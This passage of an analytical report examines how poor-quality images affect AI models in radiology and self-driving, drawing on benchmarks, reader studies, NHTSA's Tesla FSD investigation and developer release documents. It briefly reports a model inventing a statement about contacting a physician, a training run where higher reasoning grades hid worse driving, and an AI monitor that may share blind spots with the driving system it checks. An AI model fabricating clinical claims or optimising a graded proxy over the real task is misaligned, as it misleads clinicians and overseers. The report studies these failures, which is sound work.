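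The patients also differ. The sickest people often can't stand or hold their breath, and staff X-ray them in bed, so poor images come with more disease. Tubes, pacemakers and other devices appear in 51 percent of the mildly poor set and 63 percent of the severely poor one. With $\pi$ for the share of X-rays that show a finding, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false alarm rate on the others,

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi s}{\pi(1+s)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

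A model that found 60 percent of the devices in the mild set, with false alarms on 20 percent of the other X-rays, would have an F1 of 0.67. It could find only 56 percent in the severe set and still score 0.67. Sensitivity can therefore fall without lowering F1, because the devices are more common in the severe set.

Zhu and colleagues have data that would avoid this problem. They found 100 pairs of X-rays in which a technologist rejected the first image and took another, so both show the same patient a few minutes apart. But they used the pairs to check the VLM that grades quality, and they illustrate the effect on drafts without scoring all the pairs. The check is also weak, because ties counted as agreement. The grader agreed with the technologists in 99 percent of cases, but one that gave every X-ray the same grade would have scored 100 percent.

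A training method that teaches R2GenGPT to learn in similar ways from good and poor images raised its F1 from 0.291 to 0.321 on mildly poor X-rays. On severely poor ones, F1 went from 0.275 to 0.277, which is no real improvement.

Any such score also treats the radiologist's report as correct, although the radiologist may have worked from the same poor image. A same-day CT scan is a better reference. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used emergency patients who had a chest radiograph and a CT scan on the same day. Three thoracic radiologists compared reports from five VLMs with those written at the time, without knowing which was which. In one case shown in the 2025 preprint of the same title, two models and the radiologist missed fluid around both lungs. In another, Lingshu left out a large collapsed lung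 that the other models described, and MedVersa invented a statement about contacting a physician. Such a statement could lead a colleague to believe that the treating doctor already knows the findings, and a multiple-choice benchmark can't detect this kind of error.

### Whether readers catch the error

A draft's mistake matters less if the radiologist corrects it. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested this by planting one to three errors in half of the drafts for 20 chest CT scans. With drafts, three readers took 24 percent less time and made 0.27 clinically significant errors per report, compared with 0.38 without. The difference in errors could easily be due to chance, and only about 15 of the reports began from a draft with planted errors. Four of the researchers, including the senior one, work part-time for a company that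 develops radiology AI.

The experiment's software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong, which made invented findings easier to catch than missing ones. GPT-4 created the drafts from existing reports rather than from the scans, so the errors did not depend on which findings were hard to see. A model working from a blurred scan would probably leave out faint findings, which the reader would also struggle to see.

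Larger experiments with simpler AI advice are less reassuring. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product with a 30 percent error rate. According to the review, nobody has directly tested whether fluent text from a generative model strengthens the effect.

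Other studies find smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy on X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered performance on a dermatology task from 51.0 to 43.9 percent. The X-ray readers gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them. At Northwestern, by contrast, the draft was nearly always ready when the radiologist opened the X-ray. The source of the advice may matter less, since *Do as AI say* found that physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

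A simple model shows why a poor image could make this worse. Suppose a radiologist thinks she sees a collapsed lung, while the draft reports none. If she weighs the two as independent evidence, then

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times L_{\text{reader}}\times L_{\text{draft}},$$

where each $L$ is how much more likely that evidence is if the lung has collapsed than if it hasn't. Say the odds start even. On a clear X-ray, what she sees has $L=20$ and she gives the draft $L=1/9$, so the odds are 20 to 9 in favour of a collapse and she corrects the draft. On a blurred one, what she sees has only $L=3$. The odds are now 3 to 9, and she leaves the draft as it is.

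Her mistake is to trust the draft as much as before, although the model worked from the same blurred X-ray. If $L$ for the draft's "none" is now only $1/2$, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of a collapse and she should correct the draft. She should give it even less weight if the blur misleads her and the model in the same way, because the formula assumes that their errors are independent. But a visibly bad X-ray may make a radiologist suspicious of any confident draft, which would help her.

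A search of journal articles, preprints and the radiology press up to early December 2026 found no experiment that gave clinicians VLM drafts of both good and poor images and counted the errors left in the signed reports. The closest study, *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* by Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), used an image classifier. Twelve radiographers each read 18 X-ray examinations, rated the image quality and decided whether the AI's output would change their mind. Their quality ratings were weakly related to trust in the AI and unrelated to changes of mind. But they rarely changed their minds, and the researchers had screened out the poorest images. A better experiment could use Zhu's retake pairs, giving readers either the rejected X-ray or the repeat, each with its own draft.

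Habit may also affect how carefully people check. Hong and colleagues at Mass General Brigham gave five radiologists AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays. Reading time fell by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* adds that the radiologists accepted more drafts without changes as the study went on, which the researchers took as a sign of growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned which drafts to trust, or they may have started to check less. The acceptance rate isn't enough to determine which happened, but only reduced checking would be dangerous when a poor X-ray appears among hundreds of good ones.

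### A system that refused, and one that would answer

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) studied Google's eye-screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and an image classifier with no language model graded the photographs for signs of disease. It rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, about 21 percent, as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, and nurses had little time to retake photographs.

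The classifier's accuracy on good photographs had not predicted the problems that ungradable images caused. Under the study's rules, patients with ungradable images had to see an eye specialist, who might be in another town. Some would lose a day's work for a healthy eye. Nurses found this frustrating, particularly when they thought they could read the photograph themselves, and some discouraged patients from taking part. The researchers later changed the procedure so that specialists would first look at the rejected images.

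A conversational model would probably answer instead. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 393 rejected images belongs to a different patient and that 10 percent of the patients, or 39, need treatment. If the system refuses to grade the images, all 393 patients are sent to a specialist. If a model answers with 60 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity on these images, about 59 are sent. The other 334 are spared the journey, but 16 of them need treatment and go home with a normal result.

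The clinic would notice the refusals within a day, because patients complain and the waiting list grows, but it might not notice the 16 missed patients for years. People with poor photographs may also be more likely to need a doctor. A cataract, for example, clouds the photograph and is itself a reason for referral.

A conversational model could be better than a classifier with a fixed threshold if it explained what was wrong, asked for another photograph and graded what it could see, but it might not do so reliably. In Hao and Floresca's tests, whether MedGemma abstained on black retinal images depended on the order of the options. A separate quality check that runs before the model would not depend on how a question is worded. Developers have begun to build such quality scoring into commercial products for prostate MRI, but according to *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, nobody has yet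 clinically validated its effect on image quality or on the consistency of reports.

### Safeguards around the model

In a hospital, a technologist normally checks an image before it reaches the radiologist or the model, and can retake it. The rejected X-rays in Zhu's collection are examples of this safeguard working. It works least well for the patients who most need it, because a technologist can ask someone who moved to hold still, but not someone who is unconscious or struggling to breathe. Repeating a CT scan also exposes the patient to more radiation, and repeating an MRI scan may take a slot from the next patient.

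The check can also fail when a bad image looks good. Many scanners now use AI to sharpen images or to build them from less data. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, all at the US Food and Drug Administration, added an artificial lesion to a brain MRI and then reconstructed the image from one-eighth of the usual data. The lesion vanished from both the conventional reconstruction and the AI one. The conventional image was obviously poor, so a radiologist would have been careful with it, but the AI image looked fit for diagnosis.

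They also cite a study of real patients in which three readers rated low-dose CT scans with AI reconstruction slightly higher for quality than ordinary scans, 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5. But the readers found only 136 of 161 liver metastases on the low-dose scans, compared with 159 on the ordinary ones. The lower dose may explain some or all of the loss, but the quality ratings did not reflect it. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) argues that such errors, unlike familiar faults such as streaks, may be impossible to identify without a reference image. Corruption benchmarks mostly test visible damage, so they leave out this kind of failure.

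Earlier scans are another safeguard. A shadow seen two years ago is probably not a new tumour, even if today's image is too blurred to show its edges. The Northwestern model receives the patient's previous X-ray of the same body part along with the new one, so it may cope with poor images better than the models Zhu and colleagues tested without earlier X-rays. But if the new image is poor, the model could rely too much on the old one and describe the patient's lungs as they were last month. Filling in a dirty camera image from an earlier frame carries the same risk. Patients on their first visit have no earlier scan, and Bai's trial included only such patients.

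The last safeguard is another reader. At Northwestern, only senior radiologists can see the drafts, and they must attest that they interpreted the images independently, as Huang and colleagues explain in their supplement. In Bai's trial, a senior radiologist revised every report. How much this helps depends on whether the second person really looks afresh. If the first reader misses 20 percent of some finding on poor images and the second independently does the same, both miss it in 4 percent of cases. If the second reader looks afresh at only half of the reports and accepts the rest, the figure is

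$$0.2\times(0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1)=0.12,$$

or 12 percent. A signature confirms that someone took responsibility for the report, but not how closely they looked.

Second readings can also come too late. In one case at Northwestern, the emergency department discharged a patient after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung. A senior radiologist saw it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. In another, the clinical team did not note a collapsed lung until 11 hours after the X-ray, when the patient's oxygen level had suddenly dropped. Neither error involved AI. Huang and colleagues use the two cases to argue that an automatic flag could have helped, though only if the model detected the collapse on the available image.

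### When a benchmark drop is too high or too low

The share of patients with an uncaught error is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that readers miss. Suppose poor images raise the error rate from 10 to 13 percent, which matches the average accuracy loss that Liu and colleagues measured in MedQ-Deg. If readers catch 80 percent of errors on good images but only 50 percent on poor ones, the share of patients with an uncaught error more than triples, from 2 to 6.5 percent, while the benchmark shows a drop of only three points.

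Repeat scans can reverse that conclusion. If 50 of 1,000 patients have poor images, the increase is about two more uncaught errors. If technologists successfully repeat 40 of those scans, the increase falls to about one error per 2,000 patients. A benchmark that weights every corruption equally would then greatly overstate the danger, especially if it includes images that no technologist would accept. It would also overstate the danger if its questions concern details that don't affect treatment, or if earlier scans or other views show what the poor image hides.

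A model's drop in performance on poor images should also be compared with the drop for human readers. In a large chest X-ray study summarised in the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, raters found missed findings in 18.5 percent of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8 percent of their ratings of radiologists' reports. If poor images harm both equally, replacing radiologists' reports with AI reports adds little risk, however large the drop. *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, written by European specialists, expects poor images to affect AI more, because experienced readers can often compensate for a flawed image, but it also says that the effect of image quality on diagnostic AI has not been studied enough.

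The benchmark is most likely to understate the risk when seriously ill patients have poor images. In intensive care, X-rays tend to show more abnormalities, staff can rarely get a better image, and a missed collapsed lung can kill within hours. A model drafting a report also doesn't get the hint that a test question gives. Someone at home who uploads a phone picture of a scan to a chatbot has none of the hospital's safeguards. No technologist is there to reject a poor picture, the chatbot has no earlier scan unless the person adds one, and the only person reading the answer can't tell whether it is right.

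## Crash investigations and adverse-event reports

Only records from ordinary use can show that weaknesses like those found in benchmarks also occur on real roads and in real clinics. For cars in poor visibility, the most detailed public record concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver is supposed to supervise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating FSD since October 2024.

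### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Tesla cars on 17 October 2024 after receiving reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. By the time the agency closed it on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency learned of seven of the crashes through mandatory crash reports or the media, two through Tesla, and none through owners' complaints.

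The same day, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening summary, also titled NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), puts the number of cars at 3,203,754, now including model years 2025 and 2026, and lists six more incidents to examine. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. On that schedule, this one would end around September 2027.

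The alleged defect is specifically in the software meant to detect when FSD's cameras cannot see well enough and to warn the driver. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added this software, the degradation detection system, when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes with late or missing warnings, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

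The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which could mean preventing a crash or only warning the driver earlier. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 70 percent. NHTSA is concerned about the updated software as well as the original, and in March 2026 it did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

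### What has happened since March 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, it asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A less noticeable alert could make that problem worse, but the change could also be a sensible response to frequent false alarms, and Tesla's reasons are not public.

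Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that Tesla's own analysis almost certainly showed that radar detects things cameras miss. That is plausible, but a title is weak evidence. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had argued in messages to Electrek's editor that cameras alone are safer because ordinary radar adds noise.

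Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on the individual crashes and the radar document. A news search up to 5 December 2026 found no recall in this investigation and no public reply from Tesla. Tesla may have answered without the reply being made public. When the agency asked about its robotaxis in 2025, Tesla responded but requested confidentiality, and no public version was available, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxi in Austin Last Month* (2025).

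### Whether FSD contains a language model

The agency's two summaries and the July request do not mention a language model. NHTSA describes FSD as cameras and software that detect and respond to the road and project a path forward. That description would fit a VLA or a planner with no language component equally well.

The investigation covers every version of FSD released on US roads, and Tesla withholds software versions from the public crash reports. Even if Tesla clearly described its current software, we still wouldn't know what the cars in the nine crashes were running. The crashes are therefore evidence about camera-based driving in poor visibility, but they can't show whether a language model would have helped or hurt, or whether a DriveBench score would have predicted any of them.

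### Recognising that the cameras cannot see

The benchmark results on abstention and confidence come closest to the alleged defect, because NHTSA is asking whether the system detects its own loss of visibility. A drop in accuracy shows only how much that loss impairs a model. General-purpose models often failed to detect it, as when Qwen3.5 stayed confident under glare.

NHTSA asks about two versions of a "Vision Failsafe", including their training data and the thresholds at which they trigger. These appear to be classifiers trained to detect bad images, rather than a planner reporting low confidence in its own answer. Checking whether a VLM abstains would not test such a classifier, and a car with a good classifier might be safe even if its planner were always overconfident.

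The agency's requests also cover things that the benchmarks leave out.

| What NHTSA asks for | Nearest benchmark measure |
|---|---|
| How often the detector is right and wrong, for good and bad images | Abstention rates and AUROC |
| Detection distance in fog, smoke and glare | Extra collisions by distance in HIDE |
| Time from an obstruction coming into view to the alert | None in tests that score single answers |
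| Whether drivers notice the alert and can respond | None |

Timing matters because a correct warning can come too late to be useful. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver takes a time $t_r$ to react and then brakes at a rate $a$. The distance needed to stop is

$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 134 metres to stop. The alert therefore has to come at least 4.8 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle at that speed. A detector that recognised the fog one second before impact would count as correct in a test on still images but would be nearly useless on the road.

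NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers conditions that the car cannot clear for itself, and the agency notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. Scores for darkened or rainy images are therefore less relevant to this case than scores for fog and glare. Airborne dust, which the agency names alongside fog and glare, is not among DriveBench's 15 corruptions.

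A more sensitive detector would warn earlier but raise more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 10 of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 90 percent of those minutes but also triggers in 5 percent of the clear ones. It would give nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones, and a driver would soon learn to ignore it. Corruption benchmarks contain a far higher share of bad images than ordinary driving does, so a much larger share of the same detector's warnings would be correct there. NHTSA asks Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.

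The agency has also investigated the opposite error, unexpected braking. On the day it sent the July request, it closed a 2022 investigation of the problem in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That finding makes it somewhat easier to argue for a cautious detector, but a car that slows abruptly in fog may still be hit from behind.

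### Nine crashes in an unknown number of miles

Nine crashes show that FSD can crash in poor visibility without giving the driver a useful warning, but not how often this happens, which depends on how many miles owners drove with FSD in such conditions. If they drove 10 million miles, the rate would be about one crash per million miles. If they drove a billion, it would be about one per 110 million.

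Comparing poor visibility with clear conditions requires the miles for both. With $c$ for crashes and $m$ for miles, the relative risk is

$$\frac{c_{\text{poor}}/m_{\text{poor}}}{c_{\text{clear}}/m_{\text{clear}}}.$$

Suppose 5 percent of all FSD crashes happen in poor visibility. If 1 percent of FSD miles are driven in poor visibility, the crash risk per mile is about five times as high as in clear conditions. If the share of miles is 5 percent, the risk is the same in both conditions, and if it is 10 percent, the risk in poor visibility is about half that in clear conditions.

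The public crash data come from a standing order under which carmakers report certain crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA does not require them to report miles driven or the number of cars in use. A June 2026 letter to the agency from Senators Markey and Blumenthal (Senator Markey's office, 2026) quotes NHTSA's caveat that the data are not "normalized or adjusted by any measure of exposure". The letter is highly critical of Tesla and asks NHTSA to require mileage and operating conditions. The agency regards the order as an early-warning system for defects, which does not need mileage, rather than a way to compare companies.

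The July request will fill only part of the gap. NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, which would give a crash rate per mile with FSD engaged, but not by visibility. The figures also start on 1 July 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. Tesla might estimate the miles driven in poor visibility by counting those on which its detector reported degraded cameras, but this would leave out the miles on which the detector missed the degradation, which are the ones at issue.

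Even with the right mileage, comparing FSD with human drivers would be difficult, because people also crash more often when they can't see well. And if owners tend to take over when fog gets thick, FSD drives only the milder stretches, so its crash rate is lower than it would be if they left it on.

### Crashes missing from the count

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A crash in low sun would be easy to miss if nobody had labelled the recording as glare.

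Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) after finding many reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. A recent fall in reported crashes might therefore only mean that some reports have not come in yet.

The count also depends on how close to impact the system must have been active. The standing order uses 30 seconds, the July request uses 15, and Tesla's safety statistics use five, according to Senator Markey's office. If FSD loses the road in fog and the driver takes control ten seconds before hitting a barrier, the crash counts under the first two rules but not in Tesla's statistics. A longer window, however, also includes crashes that the driver caused after taking over. According to the letter, a severe crash can destroy the equipment a car uses to send its data, so automatic collection may miss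 some of the worst cases.

Outsiders can do little to check the count. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) calculates that Tesla files about 85 percent of the industry's driver-assistance crash reports, nearly 4,000 in all. Tesla redacts the description of what happened in 99.9 percent of them, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no descriptions. Lambert, whose outlet is openly critical of Tesla's camera-only approach, accepts that Tesla's large share may simply reflect more miles driven with driver assistance.

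The reports still show the city, month, vehicle and time, which Lambert matches with local news of fatal crashes. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes from an ongoing investigation of the redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Such matches can establish that a system was engaged, but not that it caused the crash or that the cameras couldn't see. The cause is also partly uncertain for the nine visibility crashes. Some of them might have happened with an attentive human driver and no FSD, so the alleged defect could have caused fewer than nine, even though the number of crashes in poor visibility is probably higher.

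### Adverse-event reports on medical AI

The closest medical equivalent is MAUDE, a public database in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the device's input data contributed to 82 percent of the events, and 16 percent of the events involved actual harm.

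The 82 percent suggests that bad input is common outside the laboratory, but it covers much more than blurred or dark images and can include cases where an image never reaches the software. The reports also predate the conversational models in MedQ-Deg and the other recent benchmarks, so they cannot show whether such a model would recognise a bad scan.

Lyell and colleagues found that mistakes in how people used a device made up only 7 percent of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm as faults in the device itself. This could mean that such mistakes are more dangerous, or that people seldom report them unless they hurt someone, while manufacturers report malfunctions routinely.

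Like the crash data, MAUDE does not record how much each product is used, and the FDA warns that its reports cannot be used to calculate rates. If one product has a hundred reports and another has ten, it may only be because hospitals use the first one more or its manufacturer reports problems more diligently.

Under-reporting is probably worse in medicine than on the road, because everyone involved knows when a car has crashed. If an AI assistant misses a small tumour on a blurred scan and the radiologist signs the report, the mistake may not be discovered for a year, if ever, and it may then look like the radiologist's error. To trace it to the software, someone would have to reopen the scan, notice the poor image and find out what the assistant had produced. If the assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that its developer does not sell as a medical device, there may be no manufacturer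 with a duty to report the mistake.

Hospitals can supply the denominator more easily than carmakers can, because they know how many scans a system has read, and a technologist or a program could grade the quality of each one. The Thai eye-screening study could report a rejection rate because it recorded every photograph. At Northwestern, grading the quality of each X-ray would have let the researchers report a separate correction rate for poor-quality images.

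It would take many scans to tell reliably whether readers using an assistant miss more on poor scans than on good ones. Suppose they miss something serious in 1 of every 1,000 good scans and 3 of every 1,000 poor ones, and that 5 percent of scans are poor. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 6,000 poor scans, and so about 120,000 scans in total, which is ten times the number of assisted reports in the Northwestern study. Someone would also have to check the scans independently for missed findings, because some errors are never reported.

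## What developers cite when they release or defend a system

Developers can test their models on degraded images before release, and they have recordings, mileage and software versions that outsiders lack. If corrupted-image benchmarks influence which driving systems developers release, the results might appear in the release documents. A developer can cite such a benchmark, report its own test of degraded images, or mention neither.

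A search up to early December 2026 covered six documents about driving models, which were checked for the names of corruption benchmarks and for separate scores for fog, glare, darkness, blur, noise or a blocked camera. Five come from NVIDIA: the paper *Alpamayo-R1*, the fact sheet *LLM Info* (2026), and three model cards (data sheets published with a model), *Alpamayo 1* (2025), *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) and *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). The sixth is *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a competition report from the self-driving company Wayve.

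The search did not cover Tesla's published claims, Wayve's safety material, Chinese carmakers, developers of medical models or the FDA's summaries of medical devices, so it cannot show whether any of these developers cite tests on corrupted images. For the robotaxi company Waymo, the search covered summaries and selected passages. These show what kind of evidence Waymo uses, but not whether that evidence includes tests with dirty or fogged cameras.

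| Document | Date | Evidence cited | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alpamayo-R1* | Nov 2025 | Path error, simulation, driving questions, road test | Varied weather in the data, no separate score |
| NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1 card | Dec 2025 | In-house recordings, simulation, road tests | Difficult weather and lighting included, no separate score |
| NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1.5 card | Mar 2026 | Driving questions, simulation, path error | Difficult weather and lighting included, no separate score |
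| NVIDIA, Alpamayo 2 Super card | Aug 2026 | Driving questions, several other tasks | Adverse weather included, no separate score |
| NVIDIA, fact sheet | Aug 2026 | Path error, reasoning, driving questions, simulation | No score for degraded images |
| Renz and colleagues | June 2024 | Driving score in a simulator | Rain, fog and night included in one score |

The search found no corruption-benchmark score in any of the six, and no separate result for degraded images.

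### What NVIDIA reports for Alpamayo

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* lists DriveBench among projects that supply questions and answers for training VLAs, but does not discuss DriveBench's results on corrupted images. Counting citations would therefore overestimate how much the corruption tests had influenced NVIDIA.

NVIDIA relies on LingoQA, a question-answering test that Wayve created. When it released Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use in August 2026, NVIDIA reported that the model ranked first on LingoQA among nearly 40 models, 15.1 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.2 ahead of GPT-4o, both older general-purpose models. NVIDIA also claimed first place on every driving benchmark it had evaluated, although its fact sheet lists GPT-5.5 ahead on a reasoning benchmark, with a score of 0.502 to Alpamayo's 0.433.

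The training data make some of these scores harder to interpret. NVIDIA lists LingoQA among the public datasets it used to train Alpamayo 1.5, so the model had probably been trained on similar questions before it scored 74.2 on the test. The list also includes NuScenes-QA, which may be one reason Alpamayo 1.5 was the most accurate of the five models that Mammen and colleagues tested on NuScenes-QA-mini, a benchmark drawn from that dataset. A DriveBench score for Alpamayo 1.5 would also be harder to interpret, because DriveBench takes its questions from DriveLM, another dataset on NVIDIA's list.

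NVIDIA's own figures also suggest that a model can answer driving questions better without planning much better paths. Alpamayo 2 Super has more than three times as many parameters as Alpamayo 1.5, and its LingoQA score is five points higher, at 79.2. But its path error is almost the same, at 0.911 metres compared with 0.916. Its simulator score is 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10, a difference that could be due to chance.

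*Alpamayo-R1* describes an experiment in which NVIDIA gave a small version of the model extra training that rewarded only the quality of its written reasoning. The average reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but path error rose slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres, and the score for agreement between reasoning and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning grade would not have seen that the driving got slightly worse. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement, path error fell to 1.92 metres.

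NVIDIA's usual measure of path error, minADE, could hide much of the damage that poor images do. Like the best-of-six NAVSIM scores, it counts only the best of six planned paths, here the one closest to the human driver's. In the paper, a small version of the model had an error of 0.96 metres by this measure, but 2.12 metres when NVIDIA scored the path that the model considered most likely. Suppose each path independently has a probability $p$ of being good. The probability that at least one of the six is good is

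$$1-(1-p)^6.$$

If fog lowers $p$, the chance that a single path is good, from 0.6 to 0.4, a car that follows one path gets a good one 20 percentage points less often, but the best-of-six score falls by only about four points, from 99.6 to 95.3 percent. These scores assume that the six paths' errors are independent. Paths from the same model tend to share errors, so the best-of-six score probably hides less of the decline than this example suggests.

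NVIDIA's simulator tests have the advantage of being closed-loop, but the early ones were small. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reasoning reduced close encounters with other road users by 25 percent, from 4 to 3 percent of 75 scenarios, a difference of less than one scenario on average. The reported 35 percent reduction in leaving the road, from 17 to 11 percent, is better supported. NVIDIA's fact sheet mistakenly gives 35 percent as the reduction in close encounters.

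In a test with degraded images, the simulator's scoring rule could also leave out some of a planner's worst failures. NVIDIA excludes incidents in which the car has strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become less reliable there. A planner that lost the road in fog might stray that far, and the score would then exclude any resulting incident.

The bad weather in NVIDIA's evaluation data is probably more realistic than artificial fog. But the cards give only overall scores, and an average over mostly clear scenes can hide poor performance in the few foggy ones. NVIDIA nevertheless advises developers to benchmark their own systems with minADE and simulator scores, which it calls "real-world metrics".

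The Alpamayo 1.5 card is also an unreliable record of what NVIDIA tested. In one field, NVIDIA repeats results from the earlier paper, including a path error for a model one-twentieth the size, followed by a note to update the number and the words "Reminder not to publish". The card also lists a simulator score of 0.81 and a path error of 1.11 metres for Alpamayo 1.5, while the fact sheet lists 1.37 and 0.916 metres. The test scenes or the scoring probably changed between the two documents, so readers can't combine their figures.

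### Waymo's safety reviews and Wayve's competition entry

Waymo describes its release decisions as risk reviews, which draw on far more than benchmark scores. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025) explain that reviewers assess a new deployment's residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company has applied its safeguards. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) presents twelve criteria for judging whether that risk is acceptable, and says the industry has no consensus on how to make the case that it is.

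Degraded images could enter a safety review in several places. Waymo's *A blueprint for AV safety* (2023) divides hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones. A camera blinded by low sun might count as an architectural hazard if engineers focus on the sensor, or as a behavioural one if they focus on what the car does next. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also commits the company to applying its methods before it drives under new operating conditions. Expanding to a foggier city should therefore require new evidence, which could include a corruption test but would also have to cover the rest of the car.

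Much of Waymo's evidence comes from simulation. In an August post, Waymo (2026) describes closed-loop tests of rare events and an AI "Critic" that looks for undesirable driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. The company writes that without a good Critic, the driving system risks evaluating its own performance.

The Critic may not be fully independent of the driving system it reviews. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all build on the same foundation model, so they could share blind spots. Suppose the Critic would catch 90 percent of driving errors if its mistakes were independent of the driving system's. If shared blind spots hid half of the errors from it and it caught 90 percent of the rest, it would miss 55 percent of all errors instead of 10 percent. However,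 a critic that reviews a drive afterwards can use later images and more computing time, which might reveal a pedestrian that the car missed.

Waymo has also defended its approach by criticising simpler ones. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo's Thirumalai, who argues that "pure end-to-end systems", which turn raw sensor data directly into driving commands, don't meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. Thirumalai may be right, but he works for a competitor, and without seeing the tests behind Waymo's conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether poor images contributed to it.

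Wayve's *CarLLaVA* won a 2024 competition in the CARLA simulator using only camera images. The routes included rain, fog and night, and the team increased the contrast of its images to help with night driving. But the official result is a single driving score of 6.87 out of 100, so a reader can't tell how much fog or darkness affected the driving.

That score also depends on making the car stop for good after a set distance, which would make no sense in a product. Renz and colleagues did this because penalties accumulate along the route. Stopping after 2,100 metres gave a score of 6.87, while stopping after 1,300 metres gave 3.93. Chance also affected the score, since three submissions of the 2,100-metre version scored between 5.3 and 6.8. *CarLLaVA* is useful evidence about research at Wayve, but not a safety case for its products.

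### Research by developers' employees

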